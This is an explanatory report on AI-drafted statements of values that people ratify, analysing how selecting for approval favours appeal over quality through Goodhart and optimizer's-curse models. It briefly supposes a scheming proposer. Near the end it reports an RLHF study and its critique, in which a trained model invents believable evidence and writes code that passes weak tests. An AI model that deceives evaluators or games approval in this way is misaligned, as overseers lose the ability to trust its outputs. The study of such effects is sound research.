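# Limiting selection pressure when people choose among many AI-drafted statements of values

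## How AI-drafted values are proposed and ratified

Some AI developers write down, in ordinary language, the values they want a system to follow, and then train the system to act on the text. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known version, Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models. In this version, a "constitution" states what the model should prioritise, avoid and balance. OpenAI keeps a comparable document, the Model Spec. The developer's staff usually write these documents themselves.

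Alternatively, an AI system can write many candidate documents and people can choose among them. Requiring human approval before anything takes effect does not guarantee safety, because picking the candidate that people approve of most selects for whatever raises approval, and people may approve of a text because it is right or because it is persuasive. This problem can arise even if the AI system has no goals of its own.

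### Why let an AI write the drafts

Anyone who writes a system's values directly has to know already what those values should be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we should not trust ourselves to know this, because our present moral views probably contain serious mistakes that we cannot see. He called the alternative indirect normativity, in which people specify a process for working out what the system should value, and the system, which may reason better than we do, carries it out.

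Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one such process in 2004 under the name coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, but only to the extent that those extrapolated wishes agree.

Propose-and-ratify is related to both approaches but more modest. The AI searches for good values and puts them into words, but actual people decide now whether to approve them. This addresses the worry that nobody could check whether an AI had extrapolated correctly. However, the people approving the values have the limits that Yudkowsky's "if" clauses were meant to remove, since they have only their current knowledge and little time to decide.

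Scale is another, simpler reason to have AI draft statements of values. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts how Anthropic built a constitution from public input. About a thousand people supplied principles through the online deliberation platform Polis, and the researchers reduced these to 75. People need time to write and sort suggestions, but a language model produces another complete draft in seconds, at almost no cost, so far more drafts can compete than any committee would write.

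### The steps, and where selection enters

In the example used throughout, an AI system writes 100 one-page charters on how it should weigh the interests of future people. Under one charter, a harm in three hundred years might count as much as the same harm today. Another might give harms less weight the further in the future they occur, and a third might put the basic needs of people now alive first and weigh all other interests equally. Two hundred people read the charters and score each from 0 to 100. In the simplest version, the charter with the highest mean score wins.

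The AI system is the proposer, the 200 people are the ratifiers, each charter is a draft, and the 100 together form the pool. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generation. The proposer writes the drafts. The probabilities with which it writes each possible draft make up the base distribution, and nobody has selected anything yet, unless someone discards drafts before the ratifiers see them.
2. Scoring. Ratifiers score every draft, or a reward model (a model trained to predict which of two texts people will prefer) scores them in the ratifiers' place. No draft drops out here, but the score fixes what any later selection will favour.
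3. Choice. One draft goes forward and 99 do not. This is the main point of selection. Taking the top score out of n drafts has the name best-of-n, and here n is 100.
4. Ratification. People accept or reject the chosen draft. A single yes-or-no vote selects only weakly. If a rejection simply brings on the next draft, and so on until one passes, the vote becomes another search for approval.
5. Redrafting. Ratifiers criticise the winner, the proposer writes new versions in the light of the criticism, and the scoring and choosing start again from a text that has already won once.

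Selection pressure is the name for how far all this moves the outcome away from a random draft and towards high approval.

Reading 100 one-page charters at three minutes each would take a ratifier five hours, and few would score the ninetieth as carefully as the first. Real systems therefore tend to have a reward model do most of the comparing at step 2 and to show people only a handful of finalists.

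The choice of proposer matters because ratifiers can choose only among the statements that the proposer tends to write. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) had language models draft constitutional norms and found that each model's drafts leaned towards their own themes. Half of the clauses from Z-AI's model were on a single theme, compared with 12 per cent of those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

### A working system: the Habermas Machine

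Google DeepMind has built and tested a system with all of these steps. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. It is designed to write a "group statement" on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, that members of a small group will endorse.

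The groups usually had five members. Each member first wrote a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. A generative language model wrote candidate statements from the opinions, and a second language model, a personalised reward model, predicted how each member would rank the candidates. The system then used the predicted rankings to choose a winner in a simulated ranked-choice election. The forum summary *Habermas Machine*, which draws on the paper's supplementary materials, reports 16 candidates for each statement and identifies the voting rule as the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay on the system, gives 32 as an example, so the number appears to be adjustable. The Schulze method suits machine-written candidates because near-copies of a statement do not split its vote.

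The members rated and ranked four statements produced in this way, and a second election, this time with real votes, picked the winner. If each of the four had been chosen from 16 drafts, the winner came from a pool of 64, of which the members had read only four. Each member then wrote a critique, the system used the same process of generation and prediction to produce revised statements, and the group voted again. Finally, the members said whether they preferred the revised winner or the first one.

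The study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. One experiment, with 75 groups, compared the system with non-professional human mediators, who could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time. In three further cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. Groups also moved closer to agreement. The gap between the shares of members for and against a position widened by about eight percentage points on average, whereas groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not shift. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, recruited to represent the UK population, gave similar results.

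*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that when the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. Choosing among drafts therefore mattered more than writing them well. Selection had also shaped the model that wrote the drafts. *Habermas Machine* explains that the developers fine-tuned the generative model in three rounds on its own output, keeping only statements that people had rated above 5 on a 7-point quality scale. As a result, the model already tended to produce text that people rate highly before the experiments began.

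An AI charter can be drafted and ratified in much the same way as the Habermas Machine's group statements, but it has a different purpose. A group statement reports what a group thinks, so the group's approval is nearly the goal itself. A charter gives an AI instructions, and the ratifiers' approval is evidence that those instructions are good but doesn't guarantee it. The group statements were also drafted from opinions the ratifiers had written themselves, which tied them to the group in a way that a charter written from scratch would not be. Even so, Tessler and colleagues concede that approval and quality can diverge, because the system does no fact-checking and may produce an ill-informed statement from ill-informed opinions.

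The ratifiers' own views also shifted, with participants reporting in 30 per cent of rounds that they had moved towards the group's view. Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that a slant in the model's statements had driven these shifts and found none. This is reassuring about that system on those questions, though nobody had trained it to argue for a position.

### AI-drafted rules for AI systems

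In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contentious topics and ranked four possible answers to each prompt. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and on average people agreed with its ranking about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI tried two ways of proposing amendments to address the remaining disagreements. In one, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. In the other, which OpenAI calls the fully automated loop, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants'.

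An AI system drafted proposals about its developer's values document, and a measure of public agreement selected among them. OpenAI's staff handled the ratification. They reviewed the proposals, reworked them by hand, adopted some and deferred or rejected others, and the participants never saw the final texts. The score also measured approval of the wording only indirectly. A warm, well-phrased sentence in the Spec raises the score only if it changes how the ranking model orders the answers, which probably makes the method less open to fine phrasing than a direct vote on charters would be. People can still rank an answer highly for its charm, and OpenAI notes that the results may change with the model that interprets the Spec. *CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), collects the values behind people's rankings as explicit scoring criteria, so that others can inspect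 why a crowd preferred an answer.

In *Beyond Preferences*, a Duke University project, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draft principles from the reasons people had given for preferring one AI response to another, and from general statements of what people want from AI. Software grouped similar principles, a model summarised each group, and the best-scoring summaries became the constitution. The scores measured how well a principle predicted people's preferences or how central it was among the statements collected. Survey participants then compared the finished constitution with one that an earlier method had inferred from preferences alone, and preferred the new one. Human approval entered at this final stage, where a choice between two constitutions exerts little selection pressure.

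Generative social choice, which combines voting theory with language models, is the purest example of selecting statements for approval. *Generative Social Choice*, by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, defines a query that takes a group of people, an approval level and a maximum length, and returns the statement that the most people in the group agree with at or above that level. The query considers every possible statement within the length limit, and a language model can only approximate it. An earlier pilot in the same line of research used this approach with hundreds of participants to produce five statements representing the American public's views on how far chatbots should personalise their answers.

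None of these projects runs the whole procedure, in which people score many complete drafts of values for an AI and the scores determine which draft is chosen. The parts exist separately, and combining them would take little engineering.

### Approval, quality and appeal

Approval is the score or vote that ratifiers give a draft. In the running example, a charter's approval is the mean of 200 scores. Quality is how well the draft meets the standard that approval should reflect. Appeal is whatever raises approval without raising quality, such as a moving first paragraph, a confident tone, or the omission of a contentious trade-off.

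Nobody can sort the features of a text into these categories by inspection. The Habermas Machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, and length affected how participants both ranked and rated them. The extra words may have carried information, which would count as quality, or only made the statements look thorough, which would count as appeal. Participants still preferred the machine's statements when Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. They also rated the "quality" of each argument regardless of their own opinion, but such a rating is still a form of approval as the term is used here, because ratifiers give it.

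Judging a charter's quality requires a standard beyond present approval. That standard could be moral truth, but it could also be how people fare once an AI acts on the charter, or how the ratifiers themselves would judge it after a year with the text, with able critics on hand and the awkward cases spelled out. The last standard is undemanding, but it is enough to separate quality from approval. If 200 people can score a charter at 85 today and regret it next year for reasons they would themselves accept, then approval is not the same as quality.

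Beltoft and colleagues follow Habermas in holding that norms are legitimate only insofar as everyone affected could agree to them in free and reasoned discussion. Some go further and deny that anything except people's approval makes one charter better than another. On that view, a draft's appeal can't be separated from its quality, so the top-scoring draft is the best by definition and selection pressure needs no limit.

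Habermas's condition does not support that last step, because it concerns what people could agree to when moved by reasons alone. A statement that scores well because of a soothing phrase has not won that kind of agreement. The condition also covers everyone affected, and a charter about future people mostly affects people who cannot be asked. Beltoft and colleagues propose that citizens suggest provisions for a constitution and a committee of 50 vote on them, but they themselves need an independent standard to test this proposal. In their computer simulation, each provision has a label, harmful or not harmful, that is hidden from voters, and the researchers use these labels to judge the result. The strict view is coherent, but hardly anyone who designs such a procedure seems to hold it consistently.

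### Persuasive winners without a scheming proposer

A scheming AI pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. If the AI proposing charters were scheming, it could fill the pool with charters that serve its own ends. That would be a grave problem, but it is separate from selection pressure, so this section assumes that the proposer has no hidden aims.

Suppose the proposer writes almost at random, and one charter in twenty happens to contain a passage that ratifiers find disarming but that doesn't improve the charter. In a pool of 100 charters, about five will contain it, and the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. If the passage adds ten points to a charter's score and the charters otherwise score much alike, the winner will very likely be one of the five. The result resembles the work of a skilled persuader, but it comes from picking the highest scorer among many drafts,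 so an auditor who searched the proposer for hidden motives would find none.

Tests of participatory procedures can miss the effect of appealing passages when they concentrate on bad faith. In the simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, malicious citizens propose harmful provisions 90 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for honest citizens. When developers, whom the simulation assumes to be honest, hold half the committee seats, the process withstands this attack until more than 55 per cent of citizens are malicious. Honest committee members also misjudge each provision with probability 0.15. If their mistakes are independent, they almost never matter, since half of an honest committee of 50 would back the same harmful provision less than once in a million votes. But a passage that makes one ratifier less critical tends to have the same effect on the others. If it raises each score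 by ten points, averaging 200 scores does not remove the increase.

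## What choosing the most-approved draft selects for

Besides quality and appeal, a charter's score depends on luck. A simple model separates the three and gives a rough size for each:

approval = quality + appeal + noise

Every term is measured in points on the ratifiers' 0-to-100 scale, relative to the average draft, so a charter with a quality of +5 is five points better than average. Noise means sampling noise, the slight variation in a charter's mean score that depends on which 200 people took part. Appeal isn't noise in this sense, because a different 200 would like the same moving first paragraph.

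In the model, the three terms vary independently from draft to draft, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). In the running example, quality and appeal each have a standard deviation of 5 points. These figures are illustrative, and they are equal to avoid favouring either term. Ratifiers' individual scores for any single charter vary much more, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Averaging 200 such scores leaves a noise variance of 20²/200 = 2. The variances of independent terms add, so approval has a variance of 25 + 25 + 2 = 52 and a standard deviation of about 7.2 points.

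### How the winner's lead divides

Suppose a charter scores 18 points above average. How much of that is quality? A normal variable with a variance of 25 behaves exactly like the sum of 25 independent normal variables that each have a variance of 1. Approval is therefore a sum of 52 such pieces, of which 25 belong to quality, 25 to appeal and 2 to noise. The pieces are statistically identical, so a high total gives no reason to credit one piece with more than another, and the best estimate for each is 1/52 of the lead. Quality then accounts for 25/52 of the 18 points, or 48 per cent. Appeal accounts for another 48 per cent and noise for the remaining 4. In general:

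expected quality = lead in approval × (variance of quality ÷ variance of approval)

The rule holds whether a charter wins a pool or is picked in some other way, because best-of-n depends only on the totals. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove the same identity in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) for a reward model whose score equals the true value plus independent noise. They call the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

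The size of the lead depends on how many drafts compete. The highest of 10 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For 100 draws the figure is 2.51, and for 1,000 it is 3.24. Multiplying by 7.2 points and dividing the result in proportion to the variances gives:

| Drafts in the pool | Winner's lead in approval | From quality | From appeal | From noise |
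|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 18.1 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 23.4 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 0.9 |

Quality rises in every row, so choosing the most-approved draft works in this model, although the approval figure overstates how well. A perfect judge of quality, picking from the same 100 drafts, would find a charter 12.5 points above average. The ratifiers' choice is 8.7 points above average, about 70 per cent of that gain. The gains slow as the pool grows: going from 10 drafts to 100 adds 3.4 points of quality, while the next 900 drafts add only 2.5. These are averages and individual winners vary, but the winner from a pool of 100 is worse than a typical draft only about 1 per cent of the time.

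The results are quite sensitive to how much appeal varies. If its standard deviation were 10 points and everything else stayed the same, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts would score 28.3 points above average, but only 5.6 of those points would come from quality. Someone who compared two proposers only by their winning scores, 28.3 and 18.1, would prefer the one that had produced the worse charter.

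A larger panel also helps, up to a point. With 10 ratifiers instead of 200, the noise variance is 40, and the winner leads by 23.8 points, of which 10.6 are luck and 6.6 are quality. With an unlimited number of ratifiers, the noise disappears, but the winner's quality is still only 8.9, barely more than with 200.

### The optimizer's curse and how to correct for it

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same overstatement in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options, and each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. A manager who always picks the option with the highest estimate will still, on average, get less value than estimated.

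In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the manager who picks it expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. With ten such options, the average disappointment is 1.54, the same as the winner's lead in a pool of 10 charters.

The result doesn't depend on bell curves. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The option the manager picks has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, which is why the manager picked it, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's does. Nobody selected the best option for its estimate, so the best option's excess averages zero, and the picked option's excess must average at least zero.

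The curse is worst when the options are equally good. If three options lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the manager finds the best one 73 per cent of the time. (The paper gave 0.22 for the disappointment. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised it to 0.54, so the curse fades more slowly than they first reported.) The curse is also weaker when the options share errors. If a proposer opened every charter with the same moving paragraph, every score would rise equally and the same charter would win. Approval would be too high for the whole pool, but selection would not add to the error, because it acts on differences between drafts.

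Ratifiers' scores estimate a charter's quality, but they are also affected by its appeal and by noise. The highest-scoring of 100 charters has an estimated quality of +18.1 and an expected true quality of +8.7, which is 9.4 points lower. Asking new ratifiers to score it would reveal only the 0.7 points due to noise, because its appeal would raise their scores too.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's remedy at length. They recommend starting with a prior, a distribution that describes how good options of this kind usually are, and combining it with the estimates by Bayes' rule before choosing. This pulls high estimates down towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the charter model, shrinkage multiplies the winner's lead over the pool average by 25/52, so if the pool averages 60, a winning score of 78.1 shrinks to 68.7.

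Shrinkage matters most when the winning draft is compared with something outside the pool. Suppose years of use have shown that an existing charter's quality is 10 points above the pool's average. The winning draft looks 8 points better than that charter on raw approval, but after shrinkage its expected quality is 1.3 points lower, so the developer should keep the existing charter.

A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* noticed that multiplying every lead in the pool by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when some estimates are less certain than others. Another commenter imagines ten boxes of coins, each labeled with a number of coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine are very rough, and the highest is 60, but each of those boxes holds 45 coins. Choosing the box labeled 60 therefore yields five fewer coins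 than choosing the one labeled 50.

The same can happen with charters if some have fewer readers. A charter that 20 people score at 16 points above average has an expected quality of +5.7, so it is a worse choice than one that 200 people score at 14 points above average, which has an expected quality of +6.7. Current statistical methods can account for this. For example, the model for correcting experimental results in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) can shrink each result by a different amount.

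As Ben-Haim objects, it is hard to say where the prior should come from. The scores supply part of it. An analyst can measure how far individual ratifiers disagree about one charter, work out the noise variance of 2, and see that the remaining variance between charters is 50. That justifies shrinking 78.1 to 77.4, which corrects the winning score for luck but not for appeal. Correcting for appeal would require splitting the 50 into quality and appeal, and approval scores can't do that, however many there are, because both raise the scores in the same way. Someone would have to judge the quality of at least a sample of charters by other means, for example by working through hard cases with experts for several months.

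### When appeal has heavier tails than quality

So far, more selection has always meant higher quality, but only because the model uses bell curves. The result changes if, with the rest of the model unchanged, one draft in 100 also contains a passage so disarming that it adds 30 points to the score and nothing to the quality. A pool of 10 rarely includes such a draft. A pool of 200 includes at least one 87 per cent of the time, and one of them usually wins. The winner had to beat only the one or two other drafts with a similar passage, so there was hardly any selection for quality.

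The winner's expected quality then falls from about 5.4 points to about 3.4 as the pool grows from 30 to 200 drafts. In a pool of 200 where no draft has the passage, it is 9.5. With 1,000 drafts, about ten contain the passage, so the choice among them depends on everything else, and expected quality rises again to about 5.2.

Quality recovers because no passage can add more than 30 points. If rarer passages could always add more, larger pools would keep containing higher-scoring ones, and quality might not recover. Distributions of this kind have heavy tails, meaning the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Power laws are the standard example.

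Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens in the limit. They write the score as true value plus a single error term, which for charters means appeal and noise together. Since noise is small here, the error is nearly all appeal. Their theorem has four conditions:

- Quality and the error are independent.
- Quality has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. If two independent errors add up to more than some very high level, it is almost certainly because one of them exceeds that level alone.
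- Quality has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. For some power p greater than 1, the ratio tᵖ × P(quality > t) ÷ P(error > t) shrinks to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the expected quality of drafts scoring above a threshold t falls back to the average quality of all drafts as t rises. In the limit, choosing a draft for its extremely high score is no better than picking one at random.

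The proof starts from a formula for the expected quality of the drafts that pass:

∫ v f(v) P(error > t − v) dv ÷ ∫ f(v) P(error > t − v) dv

Here f(v) is the density of drafts with quality v. A draft of quality v passes only if its error is at least t − v, so the formula averages quality after weighting each level by the chance of such an error. How much selection raises average quality depends on how much that chance rises with v.

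If the scale has no upper limit and the chance of an error exceeding x falls as 1/x³, five extra points of quality make a draft 17 per cent more likely to pass a threshold of 100, but only 1.5 per cent more likely to pass a threshold of 1,000. The advantage of higher quality shrinks as the threshold rises. If the error is instead normal with a standard deviation of 5, the advantage grows, and the same five points make a draft 43 times as likely to pass a threshold of 20 and about 290 times as likely to pass a threshold of 30.

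To turn this into a proof, Kwa and colleagues divide the drafts into four ranges of quality and show what each contributes when t is very high:

- Drafts far below average are rare, and they need an even larger error than the others to pass. They contribute almost nothing.
- For drafts within a moderate distance of the average, the chance of a sufficient error is nearly the same whatever their quality. They pass in their ordinary proportions, so their average quality is the ordinary average.
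- Drafts with high quality and a high error need two unusual things at once. With heavy tails, a single extreme error is far more likely than this combination.
- Drafts good enough to reach t almost unaided are rarer still, because quality has the lighter tail.

Almost every draft that passes therefore belongs to the moderate range, where passing has nothing to do with quality.

The theorem concerns drafts above a threshold, which isn't quite the same as picking the best of n, so Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 candidates. In most runs, they gave quality twice the standard deviation of the error, so ordinary differences in score mainly reflected quality. When the error was normal, the winner's quality rose steadily with n. They also tried six combinations with a moderately heavy-tailed error. In five of them, quality rose at first and began to decline somewhere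 around 100 to 1,000 candidates, and in the sixth the decline began much later. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection never noticeably raised quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which form applies. Under the theorem from Kwa and colleagues, selection becomes useless in the limit, but quality can still fall when a developer goes from 100 drafts to 10,000.

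A mean score on a 0-to-100 scale can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because it can't exceed 100. But the 30-point passage shows that a ceiling limits the damage without preventing it. Measures without a ceiling, such as the number of signatures or shares a charter collects, are probably more exposed to it.

Reward models, which may be used for most of the comparisons before people see any finalists, usually have no upper limit on their scores either. Kwa and colleagues tested one, Starling 7B-alpha, on 16,000 responses from a chat model and found that its scores looked roughly normally distributed. That is good evidence against heavy-tailed errors in that model on ordinary chat, but weaker evidence about newer models that score statements of values.

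### When appeal and quality depend on each other

If reward models have light tails and their errors are independent of quality, selecting harder should always help. But Gao and colleagues found that as they selected harder on a reward model's score, true quality first rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality.

The simplest kind of dependence between quality and appeal is a trade-off. A charter that spells out who loses under its rules is probably better for doing so, but it is also harder to like. In the normal model, quality's share of the winner's lead becomes its variance plus its covariance with appeal, divided by the variance of approval. With a standard deviation of 5 for quality and 10 for appeal, and a correlation of −0.6 between them, the numerator is 25 − 30 = −5. The best of 100 drafts then scores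 20.5 points above average in approval but has an expected quality 1.5 points below average. Selection lowers expected quality even when there are only two drafts to compare, and it does so without heavy tails. This happens only when the trade-off is strong enough and appeal varies more than quality.

A second possibility is that appeal rises with quality among ordinary drafts but not among extreme ones, which makes the problem harder to notice. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and use length as an example. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training examples, the model will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

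Reassurance might work the same way in charters. Up to a point, a charter becomes more reassuring by dealing with people's worries, and after that by leaving out the worrying cases. Suppose approval rises one point for each point of reassurance x, which has a standard deviation of 5, and quality equals x − x²/20. Quality then peaks at x = 10 and falls back to zero at x = 20. The winner's expected quality is about 4.7 points for the best of 30 drafts, 4.5 for the best of 100 and 2.9 for the best of 1,000. In a pilot with 10 or 20 drafts, higher-scoring charters would nearly always be better, so there would be no warning of the decline.

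Kwa and colleagues construct a case where a score is unsafe to select on even though it is right on average at every level of quality and has light-tailed errors. Quality has a standard deviation of 1. Drafts within one standard deviation of average quality receive scores with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 2, and all other drafts receive scores equal to their quality. The middling drafts could be vague charters, which readers interpret in very different ways, while the very good and very bad ones could be clear.

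A very high score then nearly always belongs to a middling charter with a lucky error, because an excellent charter never gets more than its due. However high the bar, the expected quality of the drafts that clear it stays within one standard deviation of average. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as exactly average. With these errors it is in fact the upper edge of the middling range, but either way quality stops improving while the scores keep rising.)

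*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and gives an example in which a heavy-tailed gap between measure and goal still leads to overoptimization. Overoptimization is the point at which selecting harder on a score makes the true result worse.

### Two measures of selection pressure

The number of drafts describes how hard best-of-n selects, but it can't be used to compare best-of-n with other kinds of rules. Two broader measures can, and both compare the distribution of winners with the base distribution.

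Each charter the proposer might write has a level u, the fraction of possible charters that score lower on approval. A random draft's level is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n drafts falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so best-of-n selection multiplies the probability of a draft at level u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact version for a model with a finite number of possible outputs.

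The multiplier is the largest factor by which a rule can raise any draft's probability. For best-of-n it is n, the value of n × uⁿ⁻¹ at the top of the ranking. The same limit follows more simply from the fact that a draft can win only if it is in the pool, and n attempts make it at most n times as likely to appear as one attempt does.

This limit is a worst-case guarantee that holds for any kind of draft and any way of scoring. If the proposer writes a dangerously seductive charter once in 10,000 attempts, the most-approved of 100 drafts will be such a charter at most 1 per cent of the time, even if the scores have heavy tails and the ratifiers are gullible. The limit guarantees nothing for a flaw that occurs once in 50 drafts, because 100 times 2 per cent is more than 100 per cent.

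KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is an average instead. It takes the factor by which selection raised the winner's probability, takes the natural logarithm of that factor, and averages over all the winners the rule might produce. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n the result is:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The log n comes from the multiplier at the top of the ranking. The subtracted term, close to 1 for large n, accounts for a typical winner being slightly below the top. The formula gives 1.4 nats for 10 drafts, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

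The formula gives only an upper limit. Beirami and colleagues show this with a model that has only two possible outputs, each equally likely. Its KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, however many samples are drawn, because after a few samples the better output is nearly always among them. The formula is almost exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice, which is a safe assumption for the exact wording of one-page charters.

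KL divergence also limits how far the average score can move. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that when scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², no rule can raise the average score by more than √(2σ² × KL). For the best of 100 charters, the limit is 19.4 points, slightly above the actual increase of 18.1. Appeal alone has a variance of 25, so no rule with the same KL divergence could raise average appeal by more than 13.4 points.

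This protection disappears when the tails are heavy. Kwa and colleagues prove that a distribution can then have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the base distribution is arbitrarily close to zero. It can reach that average by very rarely producing a draft with an enormous score.

The two measures can therefore give very different results. Suppose a rule picks a random draft 99 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one particular charter that the proposer writes once in a million attempts. Its KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, less than half that of choosing the better of two drafts, yet its multiplier is 10,000. Someone who feared one disastrous charter would want to limit the multiplier rather than rely on KL divergence.

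The choice of measure hardly matters for best-of-n alone. Mroueh gives a formula for a family of divergences that includes KL and, at one extreme, the logarithm of the multiplier, and for large n these two differ by only about one nat. The choice does matter when comparing different kinds of rules. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model step by step towards higher scores, used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare methods.

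Both measures also leave out what the ratifiers' approval depends on. The best of 100 charters has a multiplier of 100 and a KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats whether appeal has a standard deviation of 5 points or 10, but the winner's expected quality is 8.7 points in the first case and 5.6 in the second.

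## Experiments in which AI output was selected for human approval

Experiments can separate a winning charter's quality from its appeal, which approval scores alone cannot do, if the researchers can judge quality without asking the people whose approval they are measuring. For example, they can use questions with known answers, programs they can test, or factual claims they can check.

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) lists reasons why AI might be more persuasive than people. The first is that a system can write many candidate replies and use the most persuasive one, much as a politician might choose, from several speechwriters' drafts, the speech most likely to move the audience. Several teams have since measured how this kind of selection affects quality.

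### Approval and correctness before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes it better or only more convincing. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers train a reward model to imitate human judgements, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Like best-of-n, RLHF selects for approval, but it changes how the model writes instead of picking among finished drafts.

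In the reading task, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a question with two possible answers, and it had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, the model had to write a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on answers to questions like these. The other, more general model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. This crude score predicted an evaluator's verdict nearly as well as another evaluator's verdict did.

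Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question, the same time allowed per charter in the running example. For the programming task, ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

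| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

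Correctness hardly changed in any of the three runs, so the extra approval did not reflect better answers. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Their effort did not fall, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

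The trained model's wrong answers were harder to catch. Its invented evidence was more believable, and its arguments were consistent, while the untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and then the other. Its programs were more tangled, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the evaluators' tendency to accept wrong outputs grew much less.

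This became a widely cited example of ordinary training producing a misleading model. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) then examined the code and found that the model had little chance of answering correctly on the reading task. The code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer about 98 per cent of questions with the same letter.

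They then fixed the set-up for the general reward model by giving both models the full stories, switching to a newer language model that could fit them, and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent over training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 per cent in the original set-up.

Chandna and colleagues' correction is only partial, since they repaired one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. When they used the shortened stories again with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original pattern. On the programming task, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the LessWrong version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained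 most of the effect on that task. Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that many companies also have to shorten long texts, and that real evaluators don't have time to check every answer against a long document.

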